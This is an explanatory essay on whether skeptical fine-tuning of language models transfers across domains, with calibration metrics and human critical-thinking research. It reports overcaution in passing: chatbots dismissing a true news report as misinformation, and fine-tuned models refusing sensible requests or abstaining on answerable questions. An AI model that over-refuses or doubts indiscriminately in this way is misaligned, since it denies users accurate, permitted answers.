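# Does Training a Model to Be Skeptical in One Domain Transfer to Others?

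## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue and answer text. Developers can make it more skeptical by training it to state how sure it is, to admit that it does not know something, or to give little weight to an unreliable source. This training always uses particular material, such as medical questions or school mathematics. Transfer means a change in performance on material or tasks that the training left out. A model trained to be cautious about one subject might become more careful about others, stay careless about them, or grow suspicious of everything.

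Suppose a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further after its main training) to doubt weak health claims, such as those for miracle supplements or cures backed by a single testimonial. Users then ask it about three things unrelated to medicine. One pastes in a legal brief that cites a case nobody seems able to find. Another asks who taught at a certain village school in 1911, which the model has no information about. The third asks about an astonishing but true news report that a foreign army seized a head of state overnight. What should the health training change about the model's response in each case?

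Anyone would want the model to be more skeptical of the citation. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports an estimated 712 legal decisions worldwide about AI-invented content, about 90% of them from 2025, based on a database maintained by the law lecturer Damien Charlotin. If the model has learned from health claims to check who is making a claim and whether anyone can verify it, it should catch the invented case.

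The schoolteacher's case is different because nobody has made a claim, so the only thing to doubt is the answer the model is about to give. The model should decline to guess, and it is far from obvious that practice at finding flaws in supplement advertisements teaches it to do that.

By contrast, the model should look up the news report and believe it. Chatbots failed at something similar in January 2026, after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture hours later and got a flat denial, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The AI search service Perplexity suggested that such "sensational claims" probably came from misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review blames inconsistent decisions about when to search, and ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two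 days after the raid, once it searched the web. Skeptical training was not the cause, but an overly suspicious model would produce the same output, and the user could not tell the difference.

So a model that has learned only to doubt more will do well on the citation, perhaps on the schoolteacher, and badly on the news. Anyone who tests it only on bogus citations will conclude that the training worked.

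Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, ran a real experiment close to the invented one. They fine-tuned two models on 300 requests that make no sense because they treat one drug as two, each paired with a clear rejection. One such request would be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. They then tested the models on similar requests about cancer drugs, singers, writers and geography. On cancer drugs, OpenAI's GPT4o-mini rejected 12% of the senseless requests before the training and all of them afterwards, 79% with the correct reason. Meta's Llama3-8B went from rejecting 30% to rejecting 99%. Results were similar for singers, writers and geography.

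After fine-tuning, GPT4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 sensible requests and Llama3-8B with 12. Both refused more than they had before the training. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models gave reasonable explanations when they declined. That seems generous. Twenty requests is a small sample, but Llama3-8B refused eight of them, so it learned something besides logic from the training.

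### Three behaviours under one word

Part of the difficulty is that "skeptical" covers three behaviours, and each is a judgement about a different object.

A model's stated confidence is its estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. The model gives a number with each answer, say 70%, and if it is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with that number are right.

Abstention means declining to answer instead of guessing, and it rests on a judgement about whether anyone can answer the question and whether this model can. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists several problems a question can have: it may be ambiguous, lack necessary context, or ask for something no person or machine could know. The survey formalises the decision with three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how answerable the question is, how confident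 the model is in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values. The system abstains if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In between, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, such as a weighted average or a cutoff. The values score concerns harmful requests, such as a request for help building a bomb. Refusing these is a separate topic because it has nothing to do with ignorance.

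The remaining two scores show why people easily confuse confidence with abstention. A common method has the model decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, and this works in the schoolteacher example. But a model asked how old Napoleon was when he became king of Spain can subtract one date from another with complete confidence, even though it was his brother Joseph who became king. Wen and colleagues note that a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question has an answer.

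Source skepticism means giving someone else's report weight in proportion to the reliability of its source, so a good source deserves belief even when what it reports is surprising. Unlike the other behaviours, it requires evidence about who is speaking, how they would know, and what they stand to gain. A model could therefore understand the limits of its own knowledge perfectly and still accept a forged citation.

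The health-trained model in the opening case has practised only this last behaviour. The schoolteacher question requires abstention, so the training would have to transfer to a new behaviour and a new subject at once.

### How fine-tuning works

Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which they then fine-tune on far less material. Fine-tuning takes two main forms, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics of both in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*.

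Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The training data is a set D of prompts x, each with a target answer y. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to minimize the average of −log π(y|x) over D, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. For each example, −log π(y|x) is zero when the model is certain to produce the target answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

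For the health model, x might be an advertisement for a supplement and y a reply that points out the missing trial. The formula rewards producing that reply to that prompt, and nothing in it refers to evidence. The model can improve its score by learning what weak evidence looks like, or by learning to respond with disapproval to the word "supplement". If every supplement in the training set is dubious, both lessons earn the same score, and they lead to different replies only on new material.

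In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function r(x, y) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rewards can come from human preferences, or from an automatic check where the right answer is known, as in mathematics. A simple reward for honesty would give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of c for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is p − c(1 − p), which is better than the reward for "I don't know" only when p is above a threshold of c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, and 75% with a penalty of 3. A designer can therefore make the model answer less often by increasing the penalty, but this does not necessarily make it better at distinguishing the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

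Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both optimize an average over only the prompts in the training set. Jiang and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning, like other imitation learning, works less well when the situations in use differ from the demonstrations, and that the errors can compound. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own attempts, but someone still has to choose the prompts and decide what counts as a good answer.

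Training can't cover every case, partly because people have to write or check many of the examples, and Chen's group used only 300. The harder obstacle is that a training set can't include events that haven't happened yet. The ChatGPT version that *Wired* questioned had training data up to September 2024, sixteen months before the raid on Caracas, so no amount of labelling in 2024 would have helped. Testing doesn't solve the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use.

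### Near, far, and in which direction

A domain is a body of subject matter, such as medicine, law or school mathematics. The terms for transfer between domains come from research on education. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) describe transfer as positive when learning in one context improves a related performance in another, and negative when it undermines that performance. Near transfer is between closely related contexts, and far transfer is between rather different ones. If a model learns skepticism from supplement advertisements, applying it to rumours about vaccines is near transfer. Applying it to legal citations is far transfer, because the same principle holds but the material has little in common on the surface.

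Transfer can be near or far on several scales at once. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) attributes a century of inconclusive argument about far transfer to comparisons of unlike things. It sorts the studies along nine dimensions and rejects the idea of a single figure for how much far transfer there is. In the drug experiment, the move from drugs to singers was far in subject but near in form, because the requests still involved two names for one thing and a user who thought they were two things. Its success is good evidence of transfer across subjects but almost no evidence of transfer across forms of request.

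Three kinds of transfer matter most for skepticism in language models. Training might carry over to new subjects while the task stays the same. It might also carry over to new formats or tasks. For example, a model that learned to state its confidence as a number might instead have to say which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Finally, training in one of the three behaviours might carry over to another.

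Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer to new subjects and to new tasks separately. They trained models to state their confidence on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. In GPT-4.1-mini, the chance that a right answer got higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose by 17 percentage points in the trained subjects and by 5 in the new ones. Medicine was not entirely new, since the academic questions include some on health. Learning to rate single answers did not reliably help models choose between two questions, and practice at choosing did not reliably help them rate single answers. This is more surprising than the weaker transfer to new subjects, because both tasks depend on the same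 knowledge and the same uncertainty.

Results conflict on whether abstention transfers, even when only the subject changes. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions about dates and times and found that the ability carried over only weakly, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that abstention did spread beyond the trained domains. The gains were largest in mathematics, which overlapped most with its reward model, as one would expect if transfer weakens in subjects further from the training.

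Transfer between behaviours has had the least attention. Wen and colleagues describe one encouraging case, in which models trained with a method called LACIE to express calibrated confidence also began to abstain, although abstention was not the target. These behaviours are fairly closely related, since low confidence in every available answer is a good reason to give none. It is much less clear whether the same training would make a model more skeptical of its sources. If a model used a single internal measure of doubt for all its judgements, improving that measure in one domain should help in every other. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on how models assess their own thinking and found no study of whether they use one global mechanism or several domain-specific ones. The early evidence it cites suggests that the quality of this self-assessment varies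 by domain.

### When doubt spreads without judgement

The obvious reason to hope for transfer is that nobody can train a model on every topic. If caution learned in one domain doesn't carry over to others, developers must repeat the training for medicine, law, finance and other fields, and the model remains gullible or overconfident in any field they overlook.

But training can also transfer a general tendency to abstain, rather than the ability to recognize when a question has no answer. *When Silence Is Golden* trained a small model (7 billion parameters) on questions about time, then tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The model's correct abstentions rose from 7 to 33 out of 240, but its mistaken abstentions, on questions that did have an answer, rose from 44 to 134. Counting only the correct abstentions would make it look as if the model had learned the right lesson.

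Doubt about other people's claims can go wrong in the same way. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave models a briefing on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and had them rate how believable various claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The claims concerned events after the models' training data, and the models reported having no factual basis for judging them. With the briefing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82. Its rating of false claims did not fall, so the gap between them halved. The briefing was an instruction in the prompt, not fine-tuning. The damage is not inevitable, since GPT-4o-mini got better at telling true from false with the same briefing. Adding a short reminder that a persuasive tactic does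 not make a claim false fixed the problem in Gemini. True reports of an epidemic, for example, are also frightening and quote officials. With the reminder, Gemini's belief in true claims went up, its belief in false ones went down, and the gap grew to more than twice what it had been with no briefing.

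## Telling better judgement from more doubt

A model that rejects more false claims after training may be better at recognizing them, or just harder to convince of anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes these two possibilities. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* applies the theory to belief, where accepting a true claim is a hit and accepting a false one is a false alarm. A person with many false alarms may be unable to tell true claims from false ones, or may have a low threshold for accepting any claim.

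The theory assumes that the model assigns each claim a level of plausibility and accepts those above a threshold. True claims are more plausible than false ones on average, but the two overlap, so any threshold accepts some false claims or rejects some true ones. Raising the threshold reduces both hits (true claims accepted) and false alarms (false claims accepted). To reduce false alarms without losing hits, the model has to get better at telling true claims from false ones.

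Let H be the share of true claims the model accepts and F the share of false claims it accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.26) is −0.64. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim, in standard deviations. The second, the criterion c, measures where the threshold is relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the model leans towards doubt, and a negative c means it leans towards belief.

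### Doubt without discernment

Suppose a developer tests a model on equal numbers of true and false claims, then tries two kinds of skeptical training on it.

| | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 70% |
| After training A | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0 | 74% |
| After training B | 90% | 26% | 1.92 | −0.32 | 82% |

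Training A leaves d′ unchanged, apart from rounding. The model has the same information about each claim as before but now needs stronger evidence to accept one. It accepts about half as many false claims, but it also rejects 16% of the true claims it used to accept. Accuracy still rises from 70% to 74%, and H minus F rises from 40 points to 48, so neither measure shows that the model is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

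Training A improved accuracy only because the original threshold was too low for an even mix of true and false claims. If 90% of the claims were true, which is closer to the mix in a decent encyclopedia, training A would reduce accuracy from 86% to 74%, while training B would raise it to 88%. B improves on the original model whatever the mix, because it accepts just as many true claims and fewer false ones.

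Something like training A happens to people. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation by having them produce it. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analyzed all the available data on the game. In all but two cases, players became more doubtful of news in general without getting better at telling true from false. Doubt can also shift for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, people were more skeptical of headlines shown with a picture than of plain text. Showing the source had no significant effect on their skepticism or discernment.

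### Which of the two does a model learn?

In language models, the threshold seems to be much easier to move than d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of standing instructions and measured how well they refused unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. Refusing harmful requests differs from skepticism, but the same statistics apply to both. After accounting for differences between models and in the clarity of the instructions, the kind of instruction explained about 29% of the remaining variation in the threshold and 8% of that in d′. All 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse unsafe requests than when told to answer directly. Instructions to answer only when the evidence supports it produced an average d′ of 2.25, compared with 2.46 for instructions to answer directly. The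 direction of such differences varied between models, so this is only weak evidence that asking for evidence does harm, but it gives no sign that asking helps.

Those results came from instructing models, and training might change them more deeply. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested this by training the threshold and discrimination separately. They took four models that said no too often and asked them whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. To move only the threshold, they made a copy of each model, pushed the copy's internal activity in a direction associated with answering yes, and trained the original to imitate the copy. The models then accepted more actions, but their ability to tell wise actions from unwise ones did not change significantly.

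Dong and colleagues then tried the trained models on six other benchmarks, where a model must decide, for instance, whether to call a piece of software or whether a question lacks information. The threshold moved in the trained direction in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored, while discrimination stayed the same wherever they could measure it independently of the threshold. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had started out too reluctant. It mostly fell or barely changed where a model had started out too willing, with one drop of about ten points.

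Training the same four models on the correct answers had nearly the opposite result. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, and discrimination improved in every model, but the improvement did not carry over to the other benchmarks. Only the change in threshold transferred in this experiment. That is worrying for anyone hoping to train skepticism in one domain, because a test in a second domain would show a change in behaviour caused by a shifted threshold rather than better discrimination.

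This evidence has limits. The models learned to act more readily, so the experiment shows a loss of caution spreading, and a gain in caution might behave differently. Part of what they learned was just a preference for the word "yes". That can't explain everything, because on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers they shifted more than models trained only to favour "yes". The training set was also small and narrow, with about 1,200 questions about tools.

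Training can also make discrimination worse in a new domain, even when every label is correct. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, each correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it judged human chat messages to be more AI-like than AI ones, which gives a negative d′. Laubrock points out that no threshold can produce a negative d′, because a general bias towards "human" or "AI" shifts all the texts together without changing their order. Presumably the model had learned cues that indicate AI writing in news but human writing in chat.

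### Two cautions about d′

The formula gives no finite d′ when a model accepts all or none of the claims, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often. In the drug experiment, for example, GPT4o-mini rejected every senseless request about cancer drugs after its training. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The resulting d′ is finite but depends heavily on the number of questions in the test.

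The formula also assumes that plausibility varies as much among true claims as among false ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, checked the equivalent assumption for four small models' confidence in their own answers. The spread for wrong answers ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 times the spread for right ones. Suppose the ratio for claims falls in the same range, and a model starts by accepting 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, as in the table. If it raised its threshold until it accepted 26% of false claims, its d′ could be anywhere from 1.17 to 1.42 without any change in its ability to tell true claims from false ones. A difference of about 0.1 in d′ is therefore very weak evidence of a change in judgement.

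### Scoring stated confidence

If the model gives a confidence score with each answer, we can measure at every threshold instead of one, which avoids the second problem. Lower scores can still reflect either better discrimination, where confidence drops mainly for the answers that are likely to be wrong, or more doubt, where it drops by, say, 20 points for every answer.

Suppose a model gives N answers. Let q be its stated confidence in an answer, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three scores are common:

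- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|, where n is the number of answers in a bin and the sum runs over the bins.
- The Brier score is the average squared error of the confidence: (1/N) Σ (q − a)².
- AUROC takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

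Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here are two models that give the same five answers with different confidence.

| Answer | Right? | Flat model's confidence | Varied model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | No | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | No | 60% | 50% |
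| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The flat model is right 60% of the time and gives 60% as its confidence on every answer, so its ECE is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The varied model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and its one mistake is being surer of answer 4 than of answer 3. Its ECE is terrible, partly because five answers leave only one or two in each bin. But the flat model's ECE would still be perfect with a million answers. Cacioli gives a similar pair of models and concludes that ECE gives the wrong one the better score.

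The Brier score gets the order right here because it combines three terms: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy, plus a term for how unpredictable the answers are. Cacioli's earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), notes that this still does not separate sensitivity from bias. The last term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which depends on the difficulty of the questions. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.24 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time, though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases. But a model minimizes its Brier score by stating its true chance of being right, so developers can build the score into a reward for training.

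Calibration can improve a great deal with no change in discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues based confidence targets on how consistently a model answered the same question ten times. They compared the unadjusted targets with targets adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy. The adjustment reduced calibration error (ECE) by 0.27 and did not change discrimination (AUROC).

### The same confidence in a harder domain

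Expected calibration error (ECE) is especially misleading in research on transfer, because it depends on how well a model's confidence matches the difficulty of the questions. If a model always gives 80% confidence in every domain, its ECE is zero where it is right 80% of the time and 0.5 where it is right 30% of the time.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward for correct answers only, and it learned to state 85% to 100% confidence about everything. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, it was right 91% of the time and had a low ECE of 0.09. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.88. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who tested transfer on CommonsenseQA alone would have missed this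 and concluded that the model's confidence was reliable.

The error runs in the other direction too. Damani and colleagues trained another model with a reward that included the Brier score. Its ECE rose from 0.03 on the trained questions to an average of 0.21 on six other sets, but its AUROC hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. On CommonsenseQA it got 91% right, which left little room for overconfidence, so its ECE of 0.30 must have come mostly from underconfidence. On SimpleQA it was mostly overconfident, with 12% right and an ECE of 0.34. The model could still rank its answers to some extent, but its confidence didn't match how hard the new subject was.

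One score can improve while the other worsens. In Steyvers and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini raised its AUROC on common misconceptions from 0.67 to 0.73 but worsened its ECE from 0.10 to 0.18. One possible reason is that the model learned a level of confidence that was too low for questions outside its training subjects. The researchers had removed some of the easy training questions, and the model answered only 31% of the remaining questions correctly in academic subjects and 23% in mathematics.

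### How accuracy gets into AUROC

So AUROC is the better guide to transfer, but it tends to rise when the questions get easier, even if the model is no better at judging itself. In a choice between two options, a wrong answer on an easy question usually means that the evidence was unusually weak, so low confidence helps distinguish it from the right answers. On hard questions, the evidence is weak for right answers too. Under the assumptions behind d′, someone whose confidence reflects the evidence perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.66 when 69% of their answers are right, and about 0.80 when 84% are right.

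A model's accuracy nearly always changes when it moves to a new domain, and often changes with fine-tuning. Steyvers and colleagues could rule out a change in accuracy as an explanation for their gains in the trained subjects, because accuracy there changed by only about one point.

Psychologists have tried to correct for accuracy with a measure called meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person actually gave. Dividing it by the person's real d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision and lower when some of that evidence is lost. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people making two-way choices. Both AUROC and raw meta-d′ rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest tasks to the easiest. Dividing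 by d′ removed most of this effect, and the M-ratio fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Rahnev found no perfect measure, and most gave rather different results when the same people were tested again.

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, so it doesn't suit most questions that people ask a chatbot, such as "Who taught at this school in 1911?" Cacioli used the M-ratio on open-ended questions in an early version of the study, then withdrew it after realizing that the calculation forces the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does.

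The replacement, meta-information, measures how much a model's confidence reveals about whether it is right. If p is the share of right answers, the uncertainty about any one answer is E = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits. Let E′ be the average uncertainty that remains once the confidence is known. Normalized meta-information is (E − E′)/E, which runs from 0 when confidence reveals nothing about whether an answer is right to 1 when it removes all uncertainty. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and says it is sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and unsure of 40, of which 6 are right. Then E is 0.97 bits, E′ is 0.53, and knowing the model's confidence removes 46% of the uncertainty. Dividing by E adjusts for very easy and very hard domains, where there is less uncertainty to remove. Steyvers and colleagues, who use a version of this measure, caution that it still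 isn't fully independent of accuracy.

Cacioli found values between 0.15 and 0.30 for the four models on trivia questions, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to their own words. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26 points for the model with the most informative confidence, and by 17 for the one with the least. The values also varied by subject, which a single average would hide. All four models scored lowest on science and technology, where Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.08, compared with 0.28 on popular culture.

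All of these scores depend on the answers being marked correctly. Cacioli's first marking program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the Mistral model fell from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was, and the finding that less accurate models had better self-knowledge no longer held. Fine-tuning for caution tends to make answers longer and more hedged, so a marking program like that one could make a change in wording look like a change in judgement.

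## What teaching critical thinking to people has shown

Educators wondered whether careful thinking transfers long before anyone could fine-tune a model. Plato urged statesmen to study arithmetic because he believed it made even dull people quicker. Medieval scholars added logic, the humanists added Latin and Greek, and European schools taught these subjects for centuries, partly to train the mind. The theory that hard practice in one subject strengthens reasoning in all of them is known as formal discipline. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) write in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that psychologists of the early twentieth century discredited it "on the basis of rather scant evidence".

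### Latin, geometry and identical elements

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth published the best-known attack in 1901. In their experiments, people practised crossing out certain letters in a text before trying to cross out parts of speech, or practised estimating the areas of rectangles before trying rectangles of another size and shape. Practice on the first task did little to improve performance on the second. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that learning transfers only as far as two tasks share "identical elements". *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with school subjects. Learning analytic geometry should help with calculus because the two overlap, but there is no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should.

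Thorndike later tested whether studying Latin makes high school pupils cleverer. Pupils who took Latin gained no more on general tests between autumn and spring than pupils who didn't, as the psychologist Daniel Willingham recounts in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020). In the 1960s, people began to claim the same benefit for computer programming, and the results have been somewhat better. A recent meta-analysis that Willingham cites found that learning to program brought modest gains in mathematics, reasoning and creative thinking, but none in literacy, which has little overlap with programming.

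The theory of identical elements can explain afterwards why training did or didn't transfer, but it can't predict which will happen, because nobody can say in advance what an element is. For the health-trained model, the element could be the word "supplement" or the lack of a source that anyone can check. Both fit the theory, but only the second also occurs in a forged legal citation. Thorndike's tasks also gave people very little to transfer. Crossing out letters involves no principle useful for anything else, so its failure to transfer is weak evidence about whether lessons that teach such a principle would transfer.

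### Noticing that an old lesson applies

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested whether people would use the solution to one problem to solve another. In the test problem, a doctor has a ray that can destroy a tumour, but at full strength it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people first read a story about an attack on a fortress, in which the attackers split up and converge along separate roads. As Willingham tells it, people who had read the story moments earlier still couldn't solve the medical problem. Nearly everyone solved it when the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, so the hard part was thinking of the analogy.

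One explanation is that people remember the story as being about a fortress. To apply it to a tumour, they need a schema, an abstract pattern such as "converge with weak forces", and they rarely form one from a single example. Comparing two examples works better. In another experiment that Willingham describes, business students read two stories, one about international companies with a shipping problem and one about two college students planning a holiday. The same type of contract resolved both disputes. Two weeks later, students who had compared the stories were more likely to use that type of contract on a new problem than students who had just read them.

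*When and where do we apply what we learn?*, by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, divides transfer into three steps: recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it, and applying it to the new case. Gick and Holyoak's readers failed at the first step. To catch the forged citation, the health-trained model would have to treat it as a claim that needs checking, recall what it learned about checking claims, and work out how to check a citation to a court decision.

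Failure at each step suggests a different remedy. A reminder is enough for someone who doesn't recognise the situation, and a list of rules is enough for someone who has forgotten them. Neither helps someone who has the rules in front of them but can't see how they apply to the problem.

### What the meta-analyses measured

In hundreds of studies, researchers have tried to teach people to think critically, and several meta-analyses combine the results. They report effects as the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained students, in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.30, a randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one a little under 60% of the time.

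Philip Abrami and colleagues published the two largest meta-analyses on teaching critical thinking. The first, in 2008, found an average effect of 0.34 across 117 studies. The second, in 2015, covered studies from 1930 to 2009 and excluded those with weak designs or tests. According to TUM Clearinghouse's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, a summary for teachers, the second found an average effect of 0.30 on general critical thinking (from 341 effects) and 0.57 on critical thinking about a course's subject matter (from 97 effects).

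We would expect that difference if skills transfer weakly from the trained subject, but it doesn't measure the loss cleanly, because different studies contributed to each average. The 0.30 also doesn't show that the skill transferred far, because the questions on a general test may be much like the exercises in the lessons, even though the subject is different. Willingham complains that evaluations of thinking programmes usually test people on the same sort of task they practised. He reports that when investigators tested for transfer properly, the gains were absent, or modest and quick to fade.

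*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) examines how much students' critical thinking improves over their time at college, whatever they study. It reports substantial gains in both their skills and their inclination to think critically. Students also get older at college, and some drop out, so the teaching may not account for the whole gain. More tellingly, efforts to build critical thinking into a whole curriculum did not necessarily add anything in the long term.

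Sala and colleagues studied far transfer from cognitive training, not from teaching critical thinking. Cognitive training tries to strengthen general mental abilities through memory exercises, video games, music or chess. They combined meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. Memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations. This effect fell to 0.19 when they kept only comparisons with people who had done some other demanding activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Memory training also appeared to improve reasoning, language and other abilities by 0.12 standard deviations, but the same corrections reduced that effect to 0.01.

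| Training | What the test measured | Average effect | Does it test transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking (Abrami, 2015) | Critical thinking about the course's subject | 0.57 | Hardly |
| Critical thinking (Abrami, 2015) | General critical thinking | 0.30 | To new subjects, but often on familiar tasks |
| Critical thinking (Abrami, 2015) | Inclination to think critically | 0.23 | Not directly |
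| Critical thinking (Abrami, 2015) | Knowledge of the course's subject | 0.33 | No, this is ordinary learning |
| Time at college (Huber and Kuncel) | Critical thinking skills and inclination | "Substantial" | No, there is no single trained task |
| Memory exercises (Sala) | Other memory tasks | 0.30, or 0.19 corrected | Near transfer |
| Memory exercises (Sala) | Reasoning, language, speed | 0.12, or 0.01 corrected | Far transfer |

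Sala and colleagues call the lack of generalization "an invariant of human cognition", but their data support the narrower claim that practice alone doesn't strengthen general abilities. Someone who practises remembering sequences learns no principle that applies to an argument or a news report. A course on judging evidence does teach such principles, so the failure of memory training to generalize doesn't imply that the course would fail too.

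Results in this research depend heavily on the comparison group. Music lessons appeared to improve children's other abilities by 0.19 standard deviations, but by only 0.03 when the comparison group also had a demanding activity. Experiments on models should likewise compare a model fine-tuned on skeptical answers with one fine-tuned on ordinary answers to the same questions, because any fine-tuning may change how a model responds.

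### Four kinds of help

Van Peppen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills*, designed an experiment to find out at which of the three steps far transfer tends to fail. They ran it once with 196 psychology students in a laboratory and once with 104 biology and chemistry students in their classroom. After exclusions, they analysed data from 188 and 97 students, respectively.

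The students learned to judge conditional syllogisms, arguments that start from a rule of the form "if p, then q". Given such a rule, it is valid to conclude that q is true because p is true, or that p is false because q is false. It is invalid to conclude that p is true because q is true, or that q is false because p is false. People tend to accept an invalid argument when they like its conclusion and reject a valid one when they don't. Half the problems had an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and the other half had a valid argument with an unbelievable one. A student who had merely become more suspicious and called every argument invalid would get half of them wrong.

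All the students took a first test, watched a 15-minute video, and did four practice problems with feedback and worked solutions. After a short break, they took a second test with three kinds of problem. The first kept the trained form but used new stories. The second tested near transfer by placing the same kind of argument in a short news item or article. The third tested far transfer with the Wason selection task, which the lesson had not covered.

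In one Wason problem, the rule was that signs of an unnatural death lead to an autopsy. Four files each showed one fact: an unnatural death, a natural death, an autopsy, or no autopsy. To check the rule, the student must open the file showing an unnatural death and the file showing no autopsy, since only those could reveal a violation. The logic is the same as in the syllogisms, but the student has to use all four forms at once and look for evidence against a rule instead of judging a finished argument.

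| Share of available points | Laboratory, before | Laboratory, after | Classroom, before | Classroom, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained problems, new stories | 42% | 65% | 38% | 65% |
| Same logic in news items (near) | 25% | 61% | 22% | 52% |
| Wason tasks (far) | 17% | 35% | 17% | 36% |

Scores on the Wason tasks doubled from a very low base, but students still missed almost two thirds of the points. The study had no untrained group, so part of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice. Van Peppen and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't show that the lesson caused the gains.

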